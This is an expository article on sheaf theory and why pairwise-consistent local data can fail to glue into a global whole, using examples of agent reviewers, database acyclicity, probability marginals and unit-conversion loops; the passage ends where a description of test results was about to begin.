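# Sheaf theory and the failure of local guarantees to combine into a global one

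## Local checks, global guarantees and what a sheaf is

Sheaf theory is the branch of mathematics that studies when data on the parts of something come from data on the whole. It began in topology in the 1940s. Researchers now also apply it to quantum measurements, sensor networks and distributed computer systems, where an observer can usually inspect the parts but not the whole. Its central question already arises in a system with three agents and three checks.

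*Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) uses an example with three agents to explain how a team of AI agents can pass every review and still deliver something impossible. Agents A, B and C each make one yes-or-no choice, such as whether their code uses the second version of a shared data format, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. One reviewer requires A = B, another B = C, and a third A ≠ C. Swapping all the 0s and 1s doesn't change any reviewer's verdict, so four rows cover all eight outcomes.

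| Values of A, B, C | A = B | B = C | A ≠ C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 or 111 | pass | pass | fail |
| 001 or 110 | pass | fail | pass |
| 011 or 100 | fail | pass | pass |
| 010 or 101 | fail | fail | fail |

Any two of the checks pass together in some row, but no row passes all three, because A = B and B = C imply A = C, which the remaining check rules out.

### The vocabulary, on three agents

A *part* is whatever one check or one observer covers. The parts here are {A, B}, {B, C} and {A, C}. An *overlap* is what parts share, where their data can be compared. For example, {A, B} and {B, C} share the agent B. Suppose for now that data on a part consist of one value for each agent in it, so that {A, B} has the four possibilities 00, 01, 10 and 11. A *restriction map* takes data on a part to what they imply for an overlap. In this example it drops one agent's value, so 01 on {A, B} restricts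 to 1 on {B}.

A *presheaf* F assigns a set F(U) of possible data to every set of agents U, and a restriction map from F(U) to F(V) whenever V is a subset of U. Restricting a set to itself must change nothing, and restricting in two steps must give the same result as restricting in one. Forgetting agents satisfies both rules, since dropping C and then B gives the same result as dropping them together.

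Now choose data for each part. If the choices agree on every overlap, they form a *compatible family*. A *global section* is a single piece of data on the whole system, here an element of F({A, B, C}). The presheaf is a *sheaf* if every compatible family comes from exactly one global section. Abramsky and Brandenburger (2011), in *The Sheaf-Theoretic Structure Of Non-Locality and Contextuality*, write the condition out for finite sets. Let the parts Uᵢ cover U, and let the data sᵢ on them satisfy

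sᵢ|Uᵢ∩Uⱼ = sⱼ|Uᵢ∩Uⱼ for all i and j,

where the bar means "restricted to". Then there must be one and only one s in F(U) with s|Uᵢ = sᵢ for every i. The full definition demands this for every U and every way of covering it. Nothing in it requires a geometric space; a list of parts and overlaps will do.

Plain values always satisfy the condition. If the parts agree on every agent they share, one can write all the values in a single list without giving any agent two different values. The three agents therefore have eight compatible families and eight global sections, matched one to one.

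Next, suppose each part keeps only the data that pass its check. {A, B} and {B, C} keep 00 and 11, while {A, C} keeps 01 and 10. There is no longer a global section, but there is no compatible family either. If A = 0, the A–B data give B = 0 and the B–C data then give C = 0, but the A–C data give C = 1. Reviewers who compare the values their agents have committed to will find this conflict over C.

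The reviewers will miss the conflict if they compare only what is still possible. In that case, the data on a part are a non-empty set of allowed combinations. The A–B and B–C reviewers each report {00, 11}, and the A–C reviewer reports {01, 10}. Restricted to any single agent, each report allows both 0 and 1, so the reports agree on every overlap and form a compatible family. A global section would be a non-empty set of triples that restricts to all three reports. Every triple in it would have to pass all three checks, but no triple does. A compatible family that comes from no global section is called a *gluing failure*.

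Heng adds that agents usually exchange possibilities of this kind (constraints, plans, ranges) rather than committed values, so the false pass matters in practice. Similarly, probabilities assigned to each part can agree on every overlap and still have no joint distribution. Abramsky and Brandenburger show that this is what physicists call contextuality.

### The map from the whole to the parts

All of this concerns one map. Take a global state, restrict it to each part, and the result is a compatible family, because pieces of one state cannot disagree about what they share. In Heng's notation the map is

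ρ: X(U) → Match({Uᵢ}),

with the global states on the left and the matching local views on the right. The sheaf condition says that ρ is a bijection, and a map can miss being a bijection in two ways.

The map from global states to local ones may fail to be one-to-one, so that two different global states look the same from every part. For example, using the sets of possibilities above, suppose one rule permits exactly the triples in which an even number of agents say yes (000, 011, 101 and 110), and another permits exactly those with an odd number (111, 100, 010 and 001). Under either rule, any two agents can show all four combinations of 0 and 1. A supervisor who receives only reports on pairs therefore cannot tell which rule is in force, even though the rules have no outcome in common. Heng calls this aliasing and proves a theorem about exactly when such missing information leaves no policy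 that always acts validly.

Or ρ may fail to be onto, in which case some compatible family comes from no global state. This is the gluing failure in the example of the three reviewers, and it can also occur with committed values when a requirement belongs to no single part. In Heng's example, two agents share a budget of 10, but each tracks only its own spending. Each may validly decide to spend 6. The agents have no variable in common, so their decisions are compatible, but no permitted global state has a total of 12.

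The computer scientist Joseph Goguen describes a subtler case in *Sheaf Semantics for Concurrent Interacting Objects*, where the parts are periods of time and fairness gives a presheaf that is not a sheaf. A scheduler is fair if it leaves no process waiting forever. Any finite record of a scheduler's behaviour is consistent with fairness, since a neglected process may still get its turn. Now suppose a scheduler never serves one of its processes. Its records over longer and longer periods all agree with one another, and each is acceptable alone, but the only infinite run that fits them all is unfair. This problem does not arise with finitely many periods, and Goguen finds that fairness satisfies a finite version of the sheaf condition.

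The two failures need different remedies. If ρ is not one-to-one, the parts record too little, and fixing that requires more observations. If ρ is not onto, comparing the parts more carefully on the same overlaps will not help, because they already agree there.

### Data on a cover and data on a graph

Authors write sheaves in two ways, and the arrows can seem to point in opposite directions.

In the convention used so far, parts are sets that together cover the system, overlaps are their intersections, and restriction maps run from a larger set to a smaller one. Work on contextuality uses this convention.

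The other version uses a graph, with a vertex for each part and an edge for each overlap. A *cellular sheaf* on the graph assigns a set or a vector space, called a stalk, to every vertex and edge, and a restriction map from each vertex's stalk to the stalk of each edge that meets it. For the three agents, the graph is a triangle. Its vertices are the parts {A, B}, {B, C} and {A, C}, and each edge is the agent that two parts share. The stalk at the vertex {A, B} is {00, 11}, the stalk at the edge A is {0, 1}, and the map from the first to the second drops B's value. A global section is a choice of one element from every stalk such that each restriction map sends the element chosen at the vertex to the element chosen at the edge. For networks, *Path Optimization Sheaves* (2020) interprets the vertex data as what a node can store and the edge data as what a link can transmit.

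The general definition, which *Sheaves, Cosheaves and Applications* (Curry, 2013) takes from earlier work, also allows triangles and higher-dimensional cells. These are useful when three or more parts share something. Maps then run from each cell to the higher-dimensional cells it borders, and going from a vertex to a triangle through an edge must give the same result as going directly. A graph has no such two-step routes to check.

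In a cellular sheaf, the map from a vertex to an edge runs from a larger region to a smaller one, even though a vertex is only the endpoint of an edge. This is because each cell stands for a region around it. Hansen and Ghrist (2018), in *Toward a Spectral Theory of Cellular Sheaves*, explain that the data of a cellular sheaf are local sections over the "open stars" of the cells. The open star of a vertex is the vertex with all the edges that meet it, and the open star of an edge in a graph is that edge alone, so the star of the edge lies inside the star of the vertex. In both conventions, maps run from part to overlap. The direction is easy to get backwards. Felber and Hummes Flores (2025), who apply cellular sheaves to distributed computing, print the map from edge to vertex in their general definition of a section, but correctly print it from vertex to edge in their later one.

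The two conventions differ in where a fault appears. Data on a cover can fail the sheaf condition, but a cellular sheaf always satisfies it. *Finite semisimplicial sets, differential graded algebras, and cellular sheaves* (2026) proves this by noting that any cover of an open star by open stars contains that star, so there is nothing to glue. A global section of a cellular sheaf is by construction a compatible family, and a gluing failure in the strict sense cannot occur. The fault appears instead as a lack of global sections, as in the triangle of committed values.

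The modeller must therefore choose carefully what to assign to the vertices. If the modeller assigns each vertex of the triangle a reviewer's set of possibilities instead of a single value, the three reports agree along every edge and so form a global section. This section means only that the reports match, and there may be no state of the agents that is consistent with all three.

With vector spaces, checking only whether a global section exists is uninformative, because assigning zero everywhere always gives one. For example, let A, B and C be real numbers and replace A ≠ C with A = −C. Then A = B = C = −A, so all three must be zero. In *Relative Obstructions and Spectral Diagnostics for Sheaves on Cell Complexes* (2026), the question is therefore whether a *nonzero* section exists.

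### Origins

The French analyst Jean Leray conceived the idea during the Second World War, most of which he spent in an officers' camp in Austria. According to Borel, Henkin and Lax in *Jean Leray (1906–1998)*, he feared that his captors would use his knowledge of fluid dynamics, so he presented himself as a topologist and researched only topology for five years. His notes of 1946 contain the first sheaves, which assign data to closed sets. By 1950 Henri Cartan had moved the definition to open sets, which opened the way to using sheaves in complex analysis and algebraic geometry. Computer scientists took up sheaves in the 1980s. In *A Sheaf-Theoretic Model of Concurrency*, Monteiro and Pereira (1986) modelled processes that interact through common behaviour at shared locations. Goguen's paper, given as a lecture in 1990 and published as an article in 1992, went further and treated any object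 as the collection of observations one can make of it over regions of space and time. Goguen proposed a "Sheaf Hypothesis", that the behaviours of all naturally arising systems in computing satisfy the sheaf condition, and compared it to the Church–Turing thesis about computable functions. In Goguen's view, fairness is not a counterexample because it is a property of systems, not the behaviour of one. The cellular version has a separate and partly forgotten history. Felber and Hummes Flores credit Curry with introducing it, but Curry credits Allen Shepard's unpublished thesis of 1985 and finds the same definition, under the name "stack", in Christopher Zeeman's thesis of 1954.

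### What cohomology adds

The definitions so far determine only whether a global section exists. Cohomology, a body of algebra, can sometimes show why one does not. For this purpose it is easier to treat each agent as a part and each check as an overlap between two agents. A check is labelled 0 if it requires two values to be the same and 1 if it requires them to be different. Around the triangle the labels are 0, 0 and 1, and their sum is odd. But any choice of values for A, B and C produces an even number of differences around the loop, since a value that changes on the way round has to change back. No choice of values can therefore pass all three checks. The conflict comes from the loop as a whole, since removing any one check opens the loop and allows the other two to pass together.

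The method mainly uses two cohomology groups. H⁰ is the space of consistent assignments. H¹ collects the patterns of disagreement on overlaps that could not have arisen from data on the parts, and it counts two patterns as the same if adjusting the data on the parts turns one into the other. A nonzero element of H¹ calculated from particular data, such as the labels 0, 0 and 1, is called an *obstruction class*, and it proves that no global assignment fits those data. The method requires data that can be added and subtracted. Yes-or-no labels allow this, but a bare set of possibilities does not, and translating such sets into algebra can lose the information that made them inconsistent. A zero obstruction then does not prove that the parts fit together.

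## Choosing the parts, their overlaps and the data to compare

The three reviewers find their conflict if they compare the values they have committed to, but not if they compare the values still possible. Much therefore depends on what a modeller chooses before calculating anything: the parts, their overlaps, the data each part carries and how much of those data to compare. In *Statistical Sheaf Modeling Methods for Measuring Qualia Structures*, Dietz and Robinson (2026) make these choices in a fixed order. They start with a directed graph, which has an arrow from each variable to every variable it determines. Next they choose a topology, a list of the groups of variables to treat together, which must include all unions and finite intersections of the groups on it. They then build a sheaf by giving each variable a set of possible values and each arrow a function. They add observations last,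 so until then the sheaf is only a hypothesis about how the variables are related, and the observations may count against it.

### Parts and overlaps

A part is usually whatever one observer can see at once. In each run of the physics experiments that Abramsky and Brandenburger model, Alice can make only one of the measurements a and a′, and Bob can make only one of b and b′. The parts are therefore the pairs {a, b}, {a, b′}, {a′, b} and {a′, b′}, and no run includes all four measurements.

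In software the modeller has more freedom. *A Categorial and Sheaf-Theoretic Semantics for Autonomic Component Ensembles* (Hernández and Sánchez-Soto, 2026) defines a part as any group of robots that currently meets some condition, such as having a low battery, so the parts change as the batteries run down. When data are spread over space or time, someone has to decide where to divide them. *SEAM* (2026), a method for checking scientific machine-learning models, divides space into regions that overlap by a set fraction, and time series into regimes, such as seasons or fault states, with windows of overlap at the transitions.

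An overlap can be a quantity that no observer reports by itself. *Sheaves are the canonical data structure for sensor integration* (Robinson, 2016) models the search for a crashed airliner. Two radio operators each report the time and direction of a signal from the emergency beacon, and a satellite reports a possible crash site. The operators overlap in the time, which neither reports alone. The satellite overlaps with each operator in a direction, since any crash site lies in some direction from each operator. Robinson advises making the topology as coarse as is practical, because someone must define and later check the restriction maps for every extra overlap.

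However, leaving out an overlap can hide a conflict. *Capability Sheaves for Compositional Agent-Harness Repair* (2026), which applies sheaves to the software around AI agents, proves that local checks and agreement on the recorded overlaps guarantee a global section only if the modeller has recorded every overlap that gluing requires. Suppose the three reviewers never compare their values for C. One can commit to A = B = 0, another to B = C = 0, and the last to A = 0 and C = 1. They agree about A and B, but nobody discovers that two of them gave C different values.

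### Joint operations among three parts

When three agents can communicate in pairs, a modeller using a cellular sheaf must decide whether to fill in the triangle they form or draw only its edges. Motta, Mambelli and Rozza (2026), in *Topological Sheaves of Irreducibility*, fill it in only if the agents can do something together that they could not imitate by passing messages in pairs within the same communication budget. A simultaneous observation or a single joint decision can meet this condition, but heavy message traffic among the three agents does not.

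Whether a triangle is filled in affects the cohomology. Suppose each agent holds a number, and each edge prescribes the difference between two of the numbers. Suitable numbers exist only if the prescribed differences cancel around the triangle. If the triangle is empty, differences that do not cancel are still admissible data, and they give a nonzero element of H¹. Filling in the triangle makes cancellation a condition on the data, so H¹ becomes zero. If the three agents have no real joint operation, filling in the triangle therefore removes the obstruction from the model without giving them any new ability. *Relative Obstructions and Spectral Diagnostics for Sheaves on Cell Complexes* fills in every triangle of the graph automatically, which spares the modeller the decision but assumes that every triangle should be filled in. With a cover, this choice does not affect gluing, because the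 sheaf condition compares parts only two at a time.

### What the restriction maps keep

A restriction map that keeps too much data produces false alarms. In an example from Dietz and Robinson, two people with synchronised clocks watch the same lightning strike from different places. They see the flash at almost the same time but hear the thunder at different times. The map to their overlap should keep the time of the flash and drop the time of the thunder, because otherwise their accurate reports will seem to conflict.

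A map that keeps too little information misses real differences. Robinson considers two cameras that photograph overlapping areas of a table covered in coins. The modeller can compare the images, the number of coins of each type, or the total value. Images rarely match exactly if the lighting differs. Total values are much easier to compare, but they cannot distinguish a dime from two nickels.

The rule that different routes must give the same result also helps catch mistakes in the maps. In one of Dietz and Robinson's examples, a direct map sends x to 2x + 17, while the other route doubles x and then adds 17. If the second route added 16 instead, the model would predict two values for the same variable, and the modeller could find the mistake before collecting any data.

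### Four kinds of data

Abramsky and Brandenburger obtain several kinds of data from one construction. They give each combination of values a weight, so that the weights sum to 1. To restrict to fewer agents, they add up the weights of all combinations that give those agents the same values. If the weights are non-negative numbers, the data are probability distributions. If the only weights are "possible" and "impossible", and adding means "at least one is possible", the data are sets of possible values. If the weights can be any real numbers, including negative ones, the data are vectors. The three reviewers get different results with each kind.

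| Kind of data | Report on {A, B} | Do the reports agree on every agent? | Is there a global section? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed values | either 00 or 11 | no | no |
| Sets of possible values | {00, 11} | yes | no |
| Probabilities | ½ for 00, ½ for 11 | yes | no |
| Vectors (negative weights allowed) | ½ for 00, ½ for 11 | yes | yes |

When the reviewers commit to values, each picks one of two acceptable combinations, so the three can commit in eight ways. In six of them the reviewers disagree about exactly one agent, and in the other two they disagree about all three. For example, if the A–B and B–C reviewers both choose 00, the A–C reviewer can choose 01, which conflicts with the B–C reviewer over C, or 10, which conflicts with the A–B reviewer over A. Some pair of reviewers always disagrees, but which pair depends on their choices and does not identify anyone at fault.

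When the reports are compared as sets of possible values, they match, and the conflict goes undetected. In *Contextuality, Cohomology and Paradox* (2015), Abramsky, Barbosa and colleagues find the same pattern in the "liar cycle", a ring of statements in which each asserts that the next is true, except the last, which asserts that the first is false. The whole ring is inconsistent, but removing any one statement makes the rest consistent. The reviewers' example is a liar cycle of three statements.

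Probabilities carry more information than sets of possibilities, and they can conflict when the sets do not. Suppose each agent says yes half the time, and any two of them differ with probability ¾. Every pair can then show all four combinations, so the sets of possibilities have a global section consisting of all eight triples, but the probabilities have no global section. At most two of the three pairs can differ in any one triple, so the three probabilities of differing can add up to no more than 2, but here they add up to 9/4. Abramsky and Brandenburger show that in the physicist John Bell's original example, too, the probabilities conflict but the possibilities do not.

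The reviewers' reports can be combined if the data are vectors, which allow negative weights. One global section assigns weight ¼ to six of the triples and −¼ to 010 and 101, the two that fail every check. Summing over C gives ½ for 00, ½ for 11 and 0 for the other two combinations, as the A–B reviewer reported, and the same weights also reproduce the other two reports. Abramsky and Brandenburger prove that such weights exist for every compatible family of probabilities. Vectors are convenient for calculation, but a global section with negative weights does not describe anything the agents could do.

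These cases are easy to confuse. In an example from Hernández and Sánchez-Soto, robots A and B agree that a terrain boundary is at height 10, as do B and C, but A and C record it at 15. These are committed values, and the A–B and A–C records disagree about A's data, so an ordinary comparison of pairs would find the error. The paper nevertheless describes this as a compatible family that fails to glue.

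### Three engineering views of one design

*Sheaves as a Means to Maintaining Consistency in Model-based Systems Engineering* (Gibson, 2026) uses committed values to coordinate teams that design different aspects of one machine. The example has an electrical, a thermal and a mechanical view, and each pair of views shares one interface. The electrical and mechanical teams share a choice among four options, such as types of connector. The electrical and thermal teams share a choice among three, such as materials that conduct heat. The thermal and mechanical teams share a choice among five, such as ways of mounting a component.

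Each team's design settles the two choices that concern it, and restriction to an overlap keeps the choice that two teams share. This gives 12 possible electrical designs, 15 thermal and 20 mechanical. Of the 3,600 ways to pick one of each, only 60 are compatible, one for each of the 4 × 3 × 5 complete designs. Gibson proves in Lean, a programming language for checking mathematical proofs, that every compatible family comes from exactly one complete design. According to Gibson, this turns integration into mechanical assembly, and ten views would need only 45 pairwise comparisons.

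The proof is correct, but it assumes that each team commits to a single design and that every combination of options is allowed. Under those assumptions, it restates the general fact that plain values always glue. A limit on the combined mass of the connector, the material and the mounting would cause the same problem as the agents' shared budget, and Gibson leaves mass and power budgets to future work. If the teams exchanged lists of acceptable combinations instead of finished designs, their lists could also match even if no complete design satisfied all three. Gibson's more general theorem does not remove these limits, because it shows only that two ways of writing the sheaf condition are equivalent. Engineers must still prove that their design data satisfy that condition.

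### Robinson's claim of universality

*Practical Systems Modeling in Categories using Sheaves* makes the much broader claim that any framework that consistently assembles local models into global ones yields a sheaf. Robinson, who wrote the paper, concludes that every systematic reductionist approach to science uses sheaves, at least in part.

The paper on sensors gives six axioms that such a framework must satisfy. The things observed form a set. Their attributes lie in spaces with a measure of distance. The groups of related things form a topology. Each sensor assigns a space of observations to one of these groups. Fixed continuous maps take observations of a larger group to observations of a smaller one, and different sequences of maps between the same two groups give the same result. The observations must also satisfy the sheaf condition.

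The last axiom defines a sheaf, so the claim is true largely by definition, and its interest depends on how often real systems satisfy the axioms. Requiring a distance excludes nothing, since one can always set the distance between any two different values to 1. But Robinson calls the topology "a true limitation". The maps can also cause difficulty. For example, the differential equation u′ = f(u) gives two maps from u to u′, f and differentiation, which disagree for most functions u. Robinson obtains a sheaf only after introducing separate copies of u and requiring them to agree.

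Some real systems violate the gluing axiom. If an airline keeps flights in one table and frequent-flier miles in another, and joins them by passenger name, two people called Bob can end up with each other's records. Robinson, who has a common name, reports from experience that some airlines have this problem. A modeller who can choose the data on a union can always satisfy the axiom by using exactly the matching combinations of data on the parts. But the global sections are then the compatible families, as in a cellular sheaf, so the reviewers' three matching reports would count as a global section. Robinson's claim therefore shows that one can build a sheaf, but not that its global sections are states the system can be in.

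### Fixing the model before seeing the results

With this much freedom, a modeller who already knows how a system performed can choose a sheaf that appears to explain it. Motta and colleagues show how sensitive the result is to the choice of sheaf. In the triangle where each edge prescribes a difference between two agents' numbers, H¹ becomes zero if one agent multiplies its number by a constant other than 1 before comparing it on one edge, as in a unit conversion. The graph has not changed, but exactly one choice of numbers now meets any prescribed differences. Conversely, two agents joined by a single edge, with no loop, can have a nonzero H¹ if the edge also requires a quantity that neither agent can supply.

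Motta and colleagues therefore ask researchers to write down the task, the criteria for success, the communication budget and the rule for including joint operations, and to freeze the sheaf before evaluating any behaviour. In their own benchmarks, they keep the sheaf for the task fixed and vary only which joint operations the system has. If a sheaf has a nonzero H¹ but systems with the relevant joint operation do no better than systems without it on the tasks the sheaf describes, Motta and colleagues count that as evidence against the researchers' interpretation of the sheaf. They give three recipes for building a sheaf.

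The simplest method builds the sheaf from shared variables. The data at each agent are its possible states or plans, the data on an overlap are the variables on which the agents must agree, and each restriction map extracts an agent's report of those variables. The system's interface specification determines the whole sheaf, so researchers have little room to adjust it later, but they will miss any dependence that the specification omits. For noisy reports, Motta and colleagues suggest adding the consistency radius, which measures how far the data are from agreeing.

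If no specification lists what the agents share, researchers can learn the restriction maps from logs of successful runs. They choose the maps that minimise the total squared disagreement across the edges. *Learning Sheaf Laplacian Optimizing Restriction Maps* (2025) also uses this total to measure how well data fit a given set of maps. Maps that send everything to zero would remove all disagreement, so the procedure must exclude them. Researchers must then freeze the maps and evaluate them on different runs, because fitting them to the evaluation runs would invalidate the result.

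The belief-fusion recipe is for agents that hold uncertain estimates. A precision matrix and an information vector together describe a Gaussian estimate. The precision matrix records how certain the estimate is, and the information vector is that matrix times the mean. Subtracting two precision matrices can give a matrix that is not a valid precision, so these matrices do not form a vector space and cannot serve directly as the data of a linear sheaf. Motta and colleagues suggest either fixing the precisions in advance and using only the information vectors, or allowing all symmetric matrices and checking separately that the precisions are valid. The restriction maps then describe what the agents observe jointly. Recalibrating a sensor changes one of these maps but not the graph, so researchers can test the maps' effect experimentally.

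## When checking every pair of parts is enough

Once a modeller has fixed the parts and their data, the test that takes the least work is to compare the parts two at a time. The three reviewers' reports pass this test, even though no choice of values satisfies all three. For some lists of parts, passing the test guarantees that some choice of values satisfies every part, and a modeller can identify these lists before collecting any data.

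### The acyclicity theorem

The result comes from database theory. A database stores its information in several tables that share some columns, and the question is whether the tables could all be extracts from one large table. Here a column is a variable, such as one agent's choice, a table lists the possible combinations of values on one part, and the large table is a global section. Beeri, Fagin, Maier and Yannakakis (1983), in *On the Desirability of Acyclic Database Schemes*, proved that agreement between every pair of tables guarantees such a large table exactly when the parts are *acyclic*.

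Parts are acyclic if they have a *join tree*, which is a tree whose nodes are the parts and in which the parts containing any given variable are connected. The chain {A, B}, {B, C}, {C, D} is its own join tree. The triangle {A, B}, {B, C}, {A, C} has none, because a tree on three parts is a path, and the two parts at its ends share a variable that the middle part lacks. Parts can have a join tree even when drawing a line between every overlapping pair creates a loop. For example, {A, B}, {A, C} and {A, D} all share A, so the lines form a triangle, but deleting any one line leaves a join tree.

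Reports whose parts form a cycle can still be consistent. If the third reviewer required A = C instead of A ≠ C, the reports would fit together on the same triangle. A join tree also doesn't ensure that a requirement is met if no part contains it. The two agents who share a budget have acyclic parts, but they can still overspend.

### Testing a list of parts

Atserias and Kolaitis (2020), in *Consistency, Acyclicity, and Positive Semirings*, describe a test that M. H. Graham devised in 1979. It repeats two steps, in any order, until neither applies:

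1. If a variable occurs in only one part, delete it from that part.
2. If one part lies inside another, delete the smaller one.

The parts are acyclic exactly when this procedure deletes everything.

In the chain, A occurs only in {A, B}, so the procedure deletes A and leaves {B}. It then deletes {B}, which lies inside {B, C}. B now occurs only in {B, C}, so that part shrinks to {C}, which the procedure deletes because it lies inside {C, D}. C and D now occur only in {C, D}, and deleting them leaves nothing.

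An example with a hub, from Atserias and Kolaitis's *Gamma Acyclicity, Annotated Relations, and Consistency Witness Functions*, has the parts {A, B, C}, {C, D, E}, {E, F, A} and {A, C, E}. The first three can be read as teams, and the fourth as a coordinator who holds every variable that two teams share. B, D and F each occur in only one part. Removing them reduces the teams' parts to {A, C}, {C, E} and {E, A}, which all lie inside the coordinator's part. Removing those three leaves only the coordinator's part, whose variables now occur nowhere else.

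In the triangle, every variable occurs in two parts and no part lies inside another, so the procedure stops before it has deleted anything.

Removing the coordinator leaves the three teams with a triangle, so removing a part can make a list of parts cyclic. Adding the part {A, B, C} to the reviewers' triangle makes it acyclic, but the reviewers still conflict. Someone must now report on all three agents together, and no non-empty report agrees with the other three, so comparing two parts now reveals the conflict. Heng uses the theorem to explain why teams of AI agents often work well when each agent reconciles only with an orchestrator. If the orchestrator holds all the shared fields, the overlaps form a tree.

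### Why the theorem holds

We can list acyclic parts in an order where all the variables a new part shares with earlier parts lie inside a single earlier part. We can then build the large table by starting with the first report and adding the others in this order, each time keeping every combination that matches on the shared variables.

Suppose the table built so far restricts correctly to all the earlier reports. The variables it shares with the next part all lie inside some earlier part P. On those variables, the table agrees with P's report, and P's report agrees with the new one because that pair passed its check. Every row of the table therefore matches some row of the new report, and every row of the new report matches some row of the table, so joining them drops no rows from either. After the last step, the table covers all the variables and restricts correctly to every report.

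This argument fails for the triangle when the third part is added. The A–B and B–C reports join into a table with two rows, 000 and 111. The A–C part shares both A and C with this table, but no single earlier part contains both. Both rows have A = C, while the A–C report allows only A ≠ C.

For the other direction, Atserias and Kolaitis construct a false pass on every cyclic list. They fix the values of some variables and ignore any part that then lies inside another. If the variables to fix are chosen correctly, one of two patterns remains. Either the variables form a ring of four or more in which only neighbours share a part, or there are three or more variables and the parts are all the sets that leave out exactly one variable. In both patterns, every variable occurs in the same number of parts, d. Let each variable take a whole-number value from 0 to d − 1. In every report except one,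 the values must add up to a multiple of d. In the remaining report, their sum must leave a remainder of 1 when divided by d.

Any two of these reports agree. Each part has at least one variable outside the overlap, and some value of that variable always gives the required remainder, so both reports allow every combination of values on the overlap. But the reports can't all hold at once, because adding up all the requirements counts each variable d times and so gives a multiple of d, while the required remainders add up to 1. For the triangle, d is 2 and the reports are those of the three reviewers.

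Reports often disagree at first because one part allows a value that its neighbour has ruled out. According to Atserias and Kolaitis, the 1983 paper also shows that parts are acyclic exactly when they have a *full reducer*, a fixed sequence of steps that each delete from one report the combinations that match nothing in another. The combinations that remain fit together, and if none remain, there is no global assignment. On the triangle, these steps delete nothing because the reviewers' reports already match in pairs.

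### Probabilities and counts

The database theorists were apparently unaware that the mathematician Nikolai Vorob'ev had published the counterpart for probability distributions in 1962. He proved that distributions that agree on every overlap are guaranteed to have a joint distribution exactly when the parts meet a condition he called regularity. Atserias and Kolaitis prove that regularity and acyclicity are the same condition.

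The construction again adds one part at a time, as in the short proof in *Indistinguishability of causal relations from limited marginals* (2016). Only the way of joining two reports changes. For the parts {A, B} and {B, C}, the rule is

p(a, b, c) = p(a, b) · p(b, c) / p(b),

with probability 0 wherever p(b) = 0. This makes A and C independent once B is known. Of all the joint distributions that fit the two reports, it has the greatest entropy, so it assumes the least beyond them.

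In the earlier example, the agents each say yes half the time, and any two differ with probability ¾. For the A–B and B–C reports alone, the rule gives a joint distribution in which A and C differ with probability ⅜. Other joint distributions can raise this to at most ½, so none fits a third report in which the probability is ¾.

Atserias and Kolaitis (2023), in *Consistency of Relations over Monoids*, study weights that can be added but never cancel out. For all such weights, checking every pair is enough only if the overlaps are acyclic. (The reviewers' reports do combine on a triangle when negative weights are allowed, because those can cancel.) Acyclic overlaps are sufficient for sets of possible values, whole-number counts and non-negative real numbers, but not for all weights of this type. They are sufficient exactly when one can always fill in a table with permitted weights to match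 any row and column totals that have the same sum.

Suppose goods come only in packs of three and five, so no count can be 1, 2, 4 or 7. One clerk records fifteen items as three orders of five, and another records the same fifteen items as five deliveries of three. The clerks agree on the total. But a delivery of three cannot be split between orders, and threes cannot add up to five, so no table of permitted counts fits both records.

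### Checking larger groups

Checking the parts three at a time exposes the conflict in the triangle, but not in a longer ring. In a ring of n agents, suppose each must give the same answer as the next, except that the last must differ from the first. As in the liar cycle, the n requirements cannot all be met together, but any n − 1 of them can. Heng concludes that no fixed group size is always enough. For any k, a ring of more than k agents has requirements that can be met k at a time but not all together.

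The ring is nevertheless easy to solve by deriving new requirements. A = B and B = C give A = C, and C = D then gives A = D. Continuing round the ring reveals the contradiction without considering more than three agents at once. Abramsky's *Notes on Presheaf Representations of Strategies and Cohomological Refinements of k-Consistency* (2022) describes the general form of this method. It starts with all acceptable assignments to at most k variables and repeatedly discards those that do not extend to another variable. If none survive, there is no global assignment. If some survive, a global assignment may still not exist, and Heng notes that for every fixed k the method fails on parity requirements over sparse but highly connected networks.

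Local guarantees do combine when the requirements are convex, provided the groups checked are large enough. A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. By Helly's theorem, if every d + 1 sets in a finite collection of convex sets in d-dimensional space have a point in common, then all the sets do. Time is one-dimensional, so checking pairs is enough to schedule a committee meeting if each member is free for one unbroken stretch of the day. If every two members have a time in common, the whole committee does, because the latest start comes no later than the earliest finish. In a plane, one must check groups of three, since the sides of a triangle meet in pairs but have no point common to all three. The group size grows with the number of quantities involved, so convex requirements on ten design parameters need checks in groups of eleven.

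Yes-or-no choices are not convex. If the three agents could answer with any number from 0 to 1, and the check A ≠ C became A + C = 1, all three checks would pass if every agent answered ½, which is neither yes nor no.

### Translations around a loop

Agents may also record the same thing in different formats, such as units or database schemas. Suppose each link between two agents carries a reversible translation, and write tᵢⱼ for the translation from agent i's format to agent j's. The translations are consistent if all the formats can describe one underlying object. This means that there are reversible encodings eᵢ of the object such that, on every link,

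tᵢⱼ = eⱼ ∘ eᵢ⁻¹,

where the right-hand side decodes from i's format and then encodes in j's. Heng proves that such encodings exist exactly when translating around every loop returns what one started with.

If the encodings exist, the translations around a loop i → j → k → i compose to

(eᵢ ∘ eₖ⁻¹) ∘ (eₖ ∘ eⱼ⁻¹) ∘ (eⱼ ∘ eᵢ⁻¹),

and everything cancels. Longer loops work the same way.

Now suppose that translating around any loop gives back the original description. Each connected piece of the network has a spanning tree, which is a set of links that connects all its agents without forming a loop. We can use one agent's format as the description of the object itself, and define the other encodings by translating outwards from that agent along the tree. The links in the tree then satisfy the equation. Any other link, from i to j, is part of a loop that goes out along the tree to i, across the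 link to j, and back along the tree. Translating around this loop gives eⱼ⁻¹ ∘ tᵢⱼ ∘ eᵢ. By assumption this changes nothing, so tᵢⱼ = eⱼ ∘ eᵢ⁻¹.

The proof also gives a fast test. With |V| agents, |E| links and c connected pieces, the trees contain |V| − c links, and each of the remaining |E| − |V| + c links needs one comparison. Ten agents all linked to one another have 45 links and more than half a million loops, but 36 comparisons are enough to check every loop.

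In Heng's example, Design, Fabrication and Cost agents record the length of one beam in metres, millimetres and inches respectively. The first conversion turns 1 m into 1000 mm. The second divides by 25 instead of 25.4 and gives 40 inches, which the third converts back to 1.016 m. A check of the faulty link alone can pass, because dividing by 25 and then multiplying by 25 returns 1000 mm. The three links form a triangle, which needs only one comparison around the loop (3 links − 3 agents + 1 = 1). Comparing the final 1.016 m with the initial 1 m reveals the error.

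However, the comparison does not show which conversion factor is wrong. If the tree consists of the first two links, the mismatch appears on the third, even though that link's factor is correct. Changing any one of the three factors could make the loop consistent, so identifying the wrong one requires outside knowledge that an inch is 25.4 mm. In larger networks, finding the smallest repair can be far harder than finding the conflict.

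Heng compared several checks on 1,800 test cases, using twenty networks that included rings, grids and networks with every possible link. Each link carried the label "same" or "opposite". The percentages below refer to the 600 cases in which Heng had flipped one label on a loop.

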